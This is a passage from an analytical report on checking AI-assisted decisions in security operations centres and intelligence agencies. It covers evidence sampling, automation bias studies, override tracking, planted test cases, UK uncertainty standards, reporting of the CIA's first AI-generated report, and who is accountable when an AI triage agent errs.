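Models that change often are an easier problem to manage. If a system recalculates its scores every day, today's score can't explain last month's decision, so the organisation has to store the old score with its date, inputs and model version. A language model may be impossible to rerun once its supplier has withdrawn it. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, US law required ODNI to set policies by December 2024 for tracking which systems a change of model affects and for documenting outside tools. ODNI's directive *Artificial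 Intelligence* (2025) requires agencies to keep data traceable only "to the maximum extent practicable".

### What to sample and what to open

Checking every claim against its evidence would usually take too long. In the triage example, analysts receive about 110 flagged alerts a day. If each record contains five claims and opening the evidence for one takes three minutes, a full check would take 27.5 hours of work every day.

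Software can check every record to confirm that the quotation appears in the stored document, the link works, the evidence is recent enough, and the model version is included. People need to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, but for routine claims they can check a random sample.

Suppose an analyst checks 100 randomly chosen citations and finds that 3 don't support their claims. The best estimate of the error rate is 3%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8.5%. This estimate is good enough to compare two products or to notice that a new version has got worse, but it offers much less protection to any single decision. If 3% of citations are wrong and the errors are independent, a decision that rests on five citations has a 14% chance of depending on at least one unsupported claim.

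Somebody should therefore always open the evidence that a serious decision depends on. One way to find it is to remove each claim in turn and see whether the recommendation changes. For the payroll server, removing the foreign address would probably reduce the threat to a routine late login, so the analyst has to check both the log entry and the location look-up. The time conversion matters less, so checking a sample of conversions is enough. A claim with only one original source also deserves a full check if acting on it would be expensive or disruptive, because no other report could reveal a mistake.

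If there is no time to do this first, the 30-day rule in ICD 206 is a useful model. The company could disconnect the server at once and complete the record the same morning, because it can reconnect the server later. Lack of time does not justify acting first when the action cannot be undone.

Closed alerts need a different kind of sample, because the evidence for closing one may be a search that found nothing. A reviewer learns little from an empty result in the record, so they have to run the search again with the correct account name and time period, and confirm that the log was recording during that period. It makes sense to sample more alerts that an agent closed after an empty search than alerts it closed on positive evidence.

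## How well people check what the system tells them

An evidence record can prevent a bad decision only if someone has time to read it. Suppose an analyst has to review 400 items in an eight-hour shift, which allows 72 seconds per item without breaks. If a full check means opening the evidence for five claims at three minutes each, it would take 15 minutes, and the analyst could fully check only 32 items. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 20 most serious items would leave about 28 seconds for each of the other 380.

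Ndichu and colleagues say analysts cope with alerts by using rules to suppress whole categories, skimming by severity, and relying too heavily on the tool's own severity score. All three let the software decide something the analyst was supposed to check. Analysts also report that they make worse decisions under a steady stream of false alarms, though this evidence comes mostly from their own impressions.

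### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call it an error of commission when people act on wrong advice, for example by disconnecting a payroll server because the system mistakenly reports an intruder. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Errors of omission are harder to prevent in alert triage, because the analyst has nothing to react to once an alert is closed.

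Anchoring is a related problem, in which people's estimates shift towards the first number they see. An analyst who would have put the chance of an intrusion at 20% might say 45% after seeing the system's 70%. Some movement is reasonable if the system is usually right. But a manager who sees both figures may treat them as independent opinions, when the analyst's estimate depends partly on the system's.

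The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Both errors have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The operators usually defaulted to the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

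A more accurate system can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 500 correct verdicts in a row has little reason to check the next one, and most of the time skipping the check saves effort and does no harm.

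### Friendly and enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people change their minds when a machine advises them. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile, judging by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then got a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

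The researchers estimated that people switched after AI advice 20% of the time if they had the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% if they had a moderate amount, and 16% if they had the most. They take this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern is plausible, but the 16% estimate is based on relatively few people, because most scored near the bottom of the scale.

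Switching can also be reasonable. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so it made sense for many of them to defer to an adviser they believed was competent. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. The last three rows of the table cover only the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture.

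| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as an estimated share of rounds where the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most useful for a security team because it estimates how often a wrong recommendation changes someone's answer. The figures in the second row are about half as large because the AI's advice was right in about half the rounds.

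The last row probably exaggerates algorithm aversion. The study counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, about 524 rounds should have had AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to reject. These figures don't reliably support the study's conclusion that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice.

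The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is more convincing, since it remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. It is unclear whether their training caused it, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested, while the adviser's description made little difference to the public.

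The design could not measure errors of omission, because nobody had the chance to correct an answer without first receiving advice.

### What security analysts ask for

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed record of analysts using a language model at work. It covers 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% were about the meaning of computer commands and 22% were requests to edit text, according to Ndichu and colleagues. Only 4% asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious, according to *AI cybersecurity study*, a statement from CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the research.

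Singh and colleagues conclude that the analysts kept the important decisions for themselves, but the study's set-up made that likely. GPT-4 could seldom have judged a whole alert, because it had no access to the company's systems or the internet, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data. The analysts were volunteers, and a few asked a large share of the questions.

An analyst who asks the model about a command can also give it more of the decision than the question suggests. If the model describes a suspicious command as routine maintenance, the analyst will probably close the alert. The researchers studied what analysts asked, but did not measure whether the answers were right or whether anyone checked them.

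*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared people's decisions with and without a language model's help, but none of the 58 participants was a professional analyst. In one task, 34 people judged three emails alone and three with help. In the other, 24 people with some knowledge of computer security judged two samples of network traffic alone and then two with help. With the model, people raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions. They also accepted its suggestions more readily when it sounded certain, whether or not it was right.

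The intrusion result is the weaker of the two, because everyone worked alone first. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

AI-written summaries are also difficult to check. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by a language model often omitted critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with the model's help took less effort and were easier to read. An analyst can spot a false statement by checking it, but is much less likely to notice an omission without reading the original records.

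Most evaluations still measure how well the tool performs rather than how it affects people. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) says these evaluations don't establish how the tools change analysts' decisions and accountability in daily work. The best direct evidence on professionals is still Microsoft's trial, in which analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the company's agent had wrongly cleared.

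### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) draws on research from other fields. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is an update on generative AI that covers 420 papers. Both papers express differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared.

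| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helped people, but the two together usually did worse than the better one alone. A company that measures only whether its analysts improve with AI could therefore miss that the AI would have done better without them.

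The average conceals a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people alone. Where the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. The 2024 analysis illustrates this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
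| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain both rows, but they did not test the idea.

The comparison with "whichever was better" is demanding because the researchers pick the winner after seeing the results, and when two scores are close, the winner may just have been lucky. A company choosing between its analysts and its software has to choose before seeing the results. The 2026 figure also rests on only 171 results, because few studies of generative AI test the AI alone. AI agents carried out the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

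Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 update people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. Results in the update were also better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, because studies that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

### The case against routine override

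The hotel-review result fits the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 argument that simple statistical rules often predicted people's behaviour at least as well as trained clinicians did. Later research in many fields has largely supported him. One reason is that a formula gives the same facts the same weight every time, whereas professional CVSS users, as an earlier section described, sometimes rate the same flaw differently on different days.

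Suppose a triage system judges 90% of alerts correctly and an analyst judges 80% correctly. If the analyst overrides the system whenever they disagree, 80% of the final decisions will be correct, the same as if the analyst had worked alone. When there are only two possible verdicts, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are correct.

Measuring accuracy means counting all errors equally, however, and some security errors cost far more than others. In the earlier cost example, a missed attack cost £50,000, the ten minutes an analyst spent examining an alert cost £10, and analysts missed a quarter of the real attacks they examined. Examining a real attack therefore saved £37,500 on average, so an alert was worth examining if the chance that it was real was more than 1 in 3,750. This means an analyst who reopens alerts that the system closed can save the company money even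 if nearly all of them are false, whereas one who closes alerts that the system flagged has to be right nearly every time. The case against overrides is therefore much stronger for closing alerts than for reopening them.

The usual reply is that people know things the model doesn't. Suppose a system closes an alert about a contractor's login because the contractor has logged in every weekday for a year. The analyst knows that the contractor left the job on Friday, but the system can't take account of that because nobody gave it the information. Jalalvand and colleagues point out that models also make confident mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

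This reply is sound, but it can justify too many overrides, since almost any alert has some unusual feature that an analyst could call an exception. It supports an override based on a fact that the system lacked and someone else can check, such as the contractor's leaving date, but gives little support to an analyst who has the same facts as the system and weighs them differently. Statistical rules have tended to outperform human judgement when both have the same facts. Once the company connects its staff records to the system, the contractor's departure is no longer a reason for human review.

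A company can settle the question for its own work by comparing its analysts' verdicts with the system's. Suppose analysts record their verdicts on 2,000 alerts before seeing the system's, and disagree with it on 200. An investigator who doesn't know which verdict came from whom then determines the correct one for each disputed alert.

| Kind of alert | Disagreements | Analyst right | System right |
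|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar users and software | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| Users or software that changed in the past month | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 70 | 130 |

Of these decisions, 130 would be wrong if analysts always had the final say, 70 if the system always did, and 40 if analysts could override the system only on recent changes. The company should check the override rule on the next few months of alerts, because it chose the dividing line after seeing the results. It should also count missed attacks separately from false alarms, for the reason given above.

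### Recording a judgement before seeing the score

This comparison works only if analysts write down a verdict and a probability before seeing the software's. Doing so also protects against anchoring. Singh and colleagues cite research in which delaying the AI's output made people less likely to over-rely on it, but more likely to ignore good advice.

In the aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Members of the public still switched to the AI's answer in about 18% of the rounds where it was wrong, so answering first is only a partial defence. The experiments can't show how much it helped, because every participant answered first.

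The main drawback is the time it takes, since analysts do the work before they get any help. A team could reserve the method for serious cases and a small random sample. Four randomly chosen alerts per shift, at 15 minutes each, take an hour. Over 250 shifts, that gives 1,000 comparisons between the analysts and the system.

### Sampling what the system ranked low

A random sample of closed alerts can put a limit on how many of them are real. If a sample of *n* contains no real attack, the rule of three gives an upper limit with about 95% confidence:

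highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Here the miss rate is the share of closed alerts that are real. If a sample of 300 closed alerts contains no real ones, the limit is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. The rule works because, if 1% of closed alerts were real, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

If a system closes nearly all of 10,000 alerts a day, a miss rate below 1% could still mean up to 100 missed attacks a day. In the earlier example, only 10 of the 10,000 alerts were real, so a useless system that closed every alert would have a miss rate of 0.1%, and a sample of 300 closed alerts would contain no real ones about 74% of the time. To show that the system misses no more than about one real alert a day, analysts would need to check 30,000 closed alerts and find no real ones. At 72 seconds each, that would take 75 eight-hour shifts.

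The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they see. If they miss a quarter, 300 reviews count as only 225, and the limit rises to 1.3%. Reviewers who know that the system closed an alert may be more inclined to agree with it, so it is better to mix closed alerts with others and hide the system's verdicts.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the spot checks in their triage system detect a failure only after it has happened. Because real attacks are rare, detection could take a long time.

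Samples are more useful for finding common faults than rare attacks. In the example with 10,000 software flaws, staff could check 300 of the 9,500 they left open to see whether the company's records describe the affected machines correctly. If 12 are on machines that the records wrongly list as unimportant, the error rate is 4%, which suggests about 380 such mistakes among the 9,500. In a sample of closed alerts, reviewers can count misdirected searches whether or not an attack was under way.

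### Inserting known test cases

Planted cases directly measure coverage, the share of attacks caught, which is very hard to estimate from a random sample. Suppose a team stages 40 harmless imitations of attacks over a month, and the system and analysts together catch 34. Coverage is 85%, with a plausible range of roughly 71% to 93%.

The estimate applies only to attacks like the ones the team staged. If all 40 imitate methods from last year's reports, the result is weak evidence about a new method. Analysts may also learn to recognise the tests, particularly if they always arrive on the same day or come from the same machine.

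A team can also test whether people are checking the system by planting wrong verdicts, as Microsoft did in its trial. Analysts rejected 54% of the planted "harmless" verdicts on malicious emails and 14% of the correct "harmless" verdicts. If they had rejected the same share of both, their checking would have provided no protection. Planting errors regularly might also keep analysts more alert. This is an inference from Lyell and Coiera's review, which found less automation bias when accuracy varied, and the trial did not test it.

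A team should plant errors only in cases whose correct outcome it controls, and reverse any action that follows. Otherwise, a test could cause the kind of outage or missed attack it was meant to prevent.

### Tracking overrides

If analysts override only 2% of the system's verdicts, the system may be excellent, or the analysts may be approving everything to get through the queue. Deliberately planting errors can help show which is happening. For each override, the team should record both verdicts, the fact that justified the change and what happened later. The team often learns the outcome when an analyst reopens an alert, because someone then investigates it, but seldom when an analyst closes one. A share of the alerts closed this way therefore needs a second review.

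An analyst's override can affect alerts that arrive long after the original case. Jalalvand and colleagues built a system that stores alerts analysts have already reviewed. When a matching alert arrives, the stored priority replaces the classifiers' priority, and the alert doesn't go back to an analyst. This saves time, but one mistaken override can lower the priority of every later match without anyone noticing. Their simulation could not show this risk because its simulated analyst never made a mistake. In a working centre, stored decisions should have an expiry date, and analysts should recheck some of the matches.

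### Keeping skills in practice

Analysts who no longer judge alerts unaided may become worse at spotting the system's mistakes. The risk is probably greatest for newcomers, who learn by handling the routine alerts that an agent takes over. Singh and colleagues studied questions from 45 analysts, 24 of whom did initial triage.

There is little evidence on how quickly these skills fade. Vaccaro and colleagues say their analysis does not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. Tariq and colleagues found that people who used the model first retained some of what they had learned when they later worked without it. But that part of the study lasted about 30 minutes and involved three unaided emails per person, so it can't show what happens to a professional after a year of relying on an agent.

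A team can measure its own skills with regular unaided practice. Suppose 12 analysts each spend part of a day every month judging 20 stored alerts with known answers, without the AI, for a total of 240 answers. If the share of correct answers fell from 85% to 75% on cases of similar difficulty, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the team could do more unaided work. The practice cases should include plenty of harmless alerts, because analysts who expect an attack in every exercise are practising a much easier task than their real one.

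## What senior officials need before they act on an AI-derived warning

Senior officials get a short assessment that somebody else wrote, and rarely see the alerts, log entries or model scores behind it. They may have to decide from that assessment whether to authorise military action, protest to another government or warn the public. Martin's *AI and Expertise* describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their "senses and sense-making" to people who can observe what they can't. An analyst who uses AI passes some of that work to a system, so the official is one step further from the evidence.

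*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how British officials handle AI-enriched intelligence. In the paper, that term covers both a report for which software translated one document and a report whose main conclusion came from a model.

The researchers worked for CETaS, the security centre of the Alan Turing Institute. Two UK bodies that would use such systems commissioned the study: the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government, and GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. GCHQ's director co-signed a foreword in favour of adopting AI.

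### An exercise with 16 officials

Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers consulted 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials through interviews and focus groups. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a simulated threat to an election. The officials received results from a fictional but technically plausible classifier.

In the exercise, senior officials questioned the AI-derived results much more closely than officials usually question other intelligence. They are normally expected to take an analyst's confidence rating at face value. A minority asked about the model's past use, test results and training, but all were uncomfortable with a model nobody could interpret and wanted supporting evidence that people could understand.

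The officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes. For example, software might detect that 200 accounts posted the same false claim within a minute. That would not show whether a foreign government, a party's supporters or a marketing company had arranged it.

They therefore saw AI output as a good reason to start an inquiry, but not as enough on its own to justify high-stakes action. This makes sense because a mistaken inquiry does much less harm than a mistaken high-stakes action. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a foreign state runs the 200 accounts. Asking the social media company for its records would do little harm even if the suspicion is wrong, but a public accusation would have a 40% chance of being false and would be hard to withdraw.

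Supporting evidence may be hard to find, since AI is most useful for detecting patterns in more material than people can read. But once the model has picked out the 200 accounts, investigators can look for simpler evidence than the pattern itself, such as a shared payment card or logins from a single office. Hughes and colleagues warn, however, that checking AI output by hand could cancel out the time the software saved.

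Technical knowledge varied widely among the 16 participants. Those who had it led the conversation, which left the others out of parts of it. One participant, who admitted to knowing very little about AI, "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". A committee in that position may appear to reach a collective judgement when it has adopted the view of its few technical members. The problem is not unique to AI. Hughes and colleagues mention evidence to the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson, the prime minister during the pandemic, struggled with statistics and charts.

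The exercise is weak evidence for how officials in general would behave. Sixteen people who discuss one scenario together influence each other, so they don't provide 16 independent results. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have acted differently because researchers were watching. The researchers also judged the level of scrutiny against what is typical for other sources. Giving a second group the same warning from a human source would have been a stronger test.

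The technology has also changed since January 2024. Officials might be less sceptical of a current language model that writes fluently and cites documents, whether or not it deserves more trust. The exercise also cannot show how company boards would react, who may receive a supplier's risk dashboard without an independent analyst to interpret it.

Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes more familiar in daily life. Familiarity would be a poor reason to ask for less, because people who use a chatbot at home don't learn from it how well a classifier detects foreign propaganda. The study also describes the opposite mistake, in which officials dismiss one system because a different one has failed publicly. In both cases, it would be better to judge the system by its own record.

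### How technical results become one rating

British intelligence assessments already have a standard way to express uncertainty. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the Probability Yardstick, which gives each range of probability a fixed description:

| Probability | Term |
|---|---|
| Above 0% to about 5% | Remote chance |
| About 10% to 20% | Highly unlikely |
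| About 25% to 35% | Unlikely |
| About 40% to just under 50% | Realistic possibility |
| About 55% to 75% | Likely or probable |
| About 80% to 90% | Highly likely |
| About 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain |

The gaps between the ranges discourage false precision but leave a probability of exactly 50% without a term. The US scale described earlier differs slightly, with "likely" extending to 80%.

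Analysts add a separate confidence rating of high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They also briefly explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

Hughes and colleagues propose a method for fitting AI into this system, called dimensionality reduction. The analyst starts with technical results, such as error rates, and details of the model's origin and training data. These become two measures, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency. The analyst combines the two into one "statistical confidence" rating, which helps determine the Yardstick term and the confidence statement in the final assessment.

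Consistency needs to be measured separately because a model that tests well may perform worse later. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which models' performance declined over time in 91% of cases, as new data became less like the training data.

Suppose a model flags a network of Welsh-language accounts as a foreign state's covert operation, a month before an election in Wales. The model was trained on English posts. It flagged the same number of networks in each of four past elections, and investigators later established which flags were right.

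| Stage | Information available | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical results | Flags were right 88%, 84% and 86% of the time in English and 58% in Welsh. The model caught 60% of all foreign networks. | None |
| Two measures | Accuracy is 79%. Consistency is moderate. | The poor result was in Welsh, and the model misses 40% of networks. |
| One rating | Statistical confidence is moderate. | The model is fairly accurate on average but erratic. |
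| Final assessment | A foreign state is "highly likely" to be running the network (moderate confidence). | The judgement depends entirely on the model. |

The most damaging loss of information comes when the analyst averages the four results. The average of 79% is close enough to 80% for the claim to count as "highly likely". The Welsh result of 58% would make it only "likely", and an official who accused a foreign government on that basis would have a 42% chance of being wrong. Even 58% may be too high if foreign networks are rarer in this election than in the earlier ones. Losing the coverage figure matters too, because an official might take the absence of other warnings to mean that there are no other networks.

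Combining accuracy and consistency in one rating can make very different models look alike. A model that was right 60% of the time in every election might also be rated "moderate", because it is consistent but not very accurate. For that model, "likely" with fairly high confidence would be a reasonable description. The model in the example has higher average accuracy, but its performance on any new election is much less certain. It would be better for accuracy to guide the Yardstick term and consistency to guide the confidence rating, since the UK system rightly keeps likelihood and confidence separate.

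The final assessment also leaves out how much the conclusion depends on AI. If an intercepted message independently supported the claim, the assessment might still hold if the model had made a mistake. In this example there is no such message, but the official can't tell that from the wording.

The existing confidence statement could include the missing facts in language that officials can understand without technical training. For example, it could read: "We have low confidence in this judgement, which relies on a model that was right only 58% of the time when it flagged Welsh-language content. Account records from the social media company could confirm or refute the judgement."

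The statement could include the percentage, even though the Yardstick normally replaces numbers with words. The UK government explains that most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so a number could seem too precise. This objection is weaker for a model's measured record, which is quantitative, provided that readers don't mistake the record for the probability of the final judgement.

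### When to mention AI and how much detail to give

Participants in the CETaS study generally agreed that most final reports need only state that AI played a part, because the analyst is still responsible for taking the model's limits into account. If the part was minor, even mentioning it might distract the reader. Too much detail about a tool can also lead officials to give it more weight than other sources.

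Hughes and colleagues recommend layered reports, with a main assessment that anyone can understand and a technical annex available on request. They also propose short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings. Officials in the exercise considered it essential to have an expert in the room, and one official could not have made a policy decision without first discussing the model with experts.

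When help is optional, the people who need it most may not ask for it. In the exercise, only a minority requested technical detail, and an official who feels out of their depth may not know what to request. The main report should therefore always include any limitation that could change the decision, such as the Welsh result, and leave the rest to the annex.

### Whether agencies can afford to ignore AI

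An agency that avoids AI can also miss threats. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets standards for British intelligence analysts. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), assessments should draw on all available and relevant sources. Hughes and colleagues argue that an agency breaches this duty if it chooses not to use AI that demonstrably provides insights other methods can't.

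Suppose an agency holds 50,000 documents about an election and its analysts have time to read 2,000. The other 48,000 are available but contribute nothing to the assessment. Software that finds the 50 most relevant among them would bring the agency closer to the standard. Hughes and colleagues also cite a US study estimating that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research.

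An intelligence officer from the US Indo-Pacific Command took a similar view at a 2026 conference hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). According to SCSP's account, *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the officer said that failing to adopt AI was riskier than adopting it.

The argument depends on the word "demonstrably". The standard also tells analysts to consider the quality and reliability of their information, so an agency would not meet it by having a poor model summarise the 48,000 documents. AI can narrow a search, which Hughes and colleagues compare to looking for a needle in the same haystack again and again. Analysts would therefore still need to sample the documents that the software set aside.

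The duty also concerns what analysts examine, not how ministers respond, so it is compatible with the officials' view that an AI finding can justify an inquiry but not, by itself, a high-stakes decision.

### Which recommendations Britain has carried out

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations in April 2024. Two would probably leave a public record if the government adopted them: official guidance on describing uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence and formal accreditation for the AI systems that analysts use.

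There is little public sign of either. The UK government published its analytical standards and its guidance on uncertainty on 24 March 2025, eleven months after the study, and neither document mentions AI. The government had listed no update to the guidance on uncertainty by June 2026. There is no known public accreditation scheme for intelligence AI, although the agencies could have introduced one in secret.

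The general standards apply to AI as one method among many. Analysts "should record" the methods they use, but only "may" mention them in the report. An auditor should therefore be able to find out that a model contributed to a judgement, but the minister who acted on it might never know. The CETaS study called for guidance on when reports should mention AI, arguing that its role is sometimes too important to omit and sometimes too minor to mention.

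Accreditation would have had two levels. A central programme would check that a system met minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and that its known biases were documented. Each agency would then decide whether the system suited a particular problem. The Welsh example shows why both checks are necessary, since a model could easily pass the general test and still be a bad choice for Welsh posts.

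The other four recommendations are layered reports, expert briefings, a review of analysts' training needs, and basic training for decision-makers. The government could have adopted any of these without announcing it, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that it did not.

### The CIA's first AI-generated report

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He described plans to build AI "coworkers" into the agency's analytic platforms within a couple of years. These tools would draft key judgements, edit for clarity, check drafts against professional standards and flag trends for analysts to review. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

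Accounts of the report differ on how much people contributed:

- The SCSP account calls it "AI-assisted".
- Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), a repost of a Politico article, calls it "autonomous". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* cites Politico and makes this "fully autonomous".
- Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes furthest in its headline, though the article also says only that the report "may be" the first of its kind.

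None of these accounts quotes Ellis on the report, so the stronger descriptions are best read as press interpretation. They also don't give the report's subject or say who checked it or whether anybody acted on it. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), a blog post by someone who attended, links it to the Directorate of Operations, which runs the agency's spies, but no official account confirms this. If the link is correct, the report may have contained only information from a source, without a judgement for policymakers, which would be a smaller step.

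Ellis said AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" and that people would make the key decisions. The first promise is hard to reconcile with software that drafts key judgements. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, describes forming hypotheses, choosing between interpretations and assessing confidence as central to an analyst's work. A draft judgement already contains a provisional hypothesis, interpretation and confidence level, and an analyst who starts from that draft may anchor on it.

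CIA director John Ratcliffe was more open about the trade-off in June, when he said the agency would take "smart risks" with AI and could not wait for a risk-free approach, but that "only people can decide which path to follow" (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). He did not explain what an official would be told about AI's part in an assessment before deciding.

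Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, argued at the April summit that analysts should be free to experiment with AI as long as policymakers don't see the unrefined results. That protects officials from raw output, but once AI drafts the judgements, a polished report may have had very little human analysis. An official would need to know whether an analyst reached the conclusion independently or only approved the AI's draft.

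## Who answers for a decision shaped by AI

Suppose an AI triage agent at a large European water company closes an alert about a contractor's login at 02:40. An intruder has stolen the contractor's password, but the agent searched the logs under a misspelt account name, found nothing and judged the login harmless. Three weeks later the company discovers that the intruder has copied the records of 80,000 customers. The vendor, three employees and the board all contributed to the mistake, and each has a reasonable excuse.

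| Who | What they did | Their excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Released an update in May that made the agent stop after one empty search instead of three | The release notes mentioned it, and the contract makes the customer responsible for checking closed alerts |
| Model owner (the employee who configures the agent) | Installed the update and kept the default settings | Had no test cases and no budget to create any |
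| Analyst | Confirmed the closure, along with 299 others that night | Had two hours for all 300, or 24 seconds each |
| Manager | Cut the night shift from two analysts to one | The business case for the agent promised that saving |
| Board | Approved the purchase and read each quarter that the agent had "resolved" 97% of alerts | Nobody explained that the figure included wrong closures |

### Scattered blame and the moral crumple zone

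Political theorists use the term "problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to an outcome that each can blame somebody else. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines make this problem worse. We normally hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control. The maker of a learning machine can't foresee everything it will do, and the operator can't control it closely, so sometimes nobody meets the conditions for blame.

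Little of the water company's failure fits that description. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would misspell this account name on this night. But the vendor chose to reduce the number of searches, the model owner installed the update without testing it, and the manager cut the shift, all ordinary decisions that they could have made differently.

Blame can also fall on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, and this protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had signalled it to close. The operators believed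 it was shut, and they received much of the blame.

The water company's analyst is likely to be blamed, even though they could not change the agent, its settings or the number of alerts. The only human name in the record of the alert is that of the analyst, who clicked "confirm". The staffing decision is in a budget file and the change to the agent is in the vendor's release notes, so an investigator who starts from the alert will reach the analyst first and may stop there.

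The main reply to worries about a responsibility gap is that existing duties already fill it. An employer answers for employees' negligence without having to foresee each mistake, and the same reasoning can cover software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A vendor's carelessness also does not reduce a manager's responsibility, since both can be fully answerable for their own decisions.

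This reply is mostly right about who pays after a failure, though contracts often limit what a vendor owes. New EU rules on defective products cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim compensation under them, so the water company couldn't use them to recover its own losses. The reply is less helpful for preventing the failure. Nobody tested the agent after the May update because it was nobody's job, and agreeing that the company must protect its customers' records wouldn't have settled whose job it was.

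### What the US intelligence directive requires

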